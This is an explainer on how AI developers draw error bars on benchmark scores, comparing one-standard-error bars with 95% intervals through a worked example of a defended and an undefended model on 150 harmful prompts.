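Even a correct error bar can mislead readers. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticizes AI developers for usually drawing bars of one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat a gap between two bars as near certainty that the scores differ. He wants developers to draw 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. NeurIPS accepts bars of one standard error as long as authors label them.

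The experiment with a defended and an undefended model shows what each choice does. Each model answers 150 harmful prompts:

| Bar | Undefended model (50%) | Defended model (40%) | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 45.9% to 54.1% | 36.0% to 44.0% | No |
| 95% interval | 42.0% to 58.0% | 32.2% to 47.8% | Yes |

If the models answered different prompts, the p-value is 0.08, so a reader relying on the standard errors would see a clear difference where the evidence is inconclusive. If the models answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value is about 0.01, so a reader relying on the 95% intervals would dismiss a significant difference.

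Checking whether error bars overlap is too lenient a test with one-standard-error bars and too strict with 95% intervals, relative to the usual 0.05 threshold. When two independent scores have equal standard errors, the p-value is about 0.16 if their one-standard-error bars just touch and about 0.006 if their 95% intervals just touch. Arawjo acknowledges the extra caution of comparing 95% intervals and considers it arguably justified, because benchmarks are imperfect measures of what they are meant to test.

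A more basic problem is that some reports don't say what their error bars show. Anthropic described some recent error bars as the result of "bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they showed a standard error or an interval. The phrase suggests that the bars reflect randomness in the answers to each problem but not in the choice of problems. Arawjo came across only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, METR's on time horizons, and METR drew them so faintly that readers could easily miss them.

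Arawjo also suggests replacing the sharp ends of error bars with a gradual fade, because readers tend to treat values just inside and just outside a bar as completely different. The bar would be solid across the 95% interval and fade out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. For the undefended model, it would be solid from 42% to 58% and almost gone at 37% and 63%.

A fading bar still shows each model separately, so it can't show whether the models answered the same prompts. To compare two models, authors can plot the gap between their scores with its own 95% interval. In the example, that interval runs from −1 to 21 points if the models answered different prompts and from 2 to 18 if they answered the same ones.
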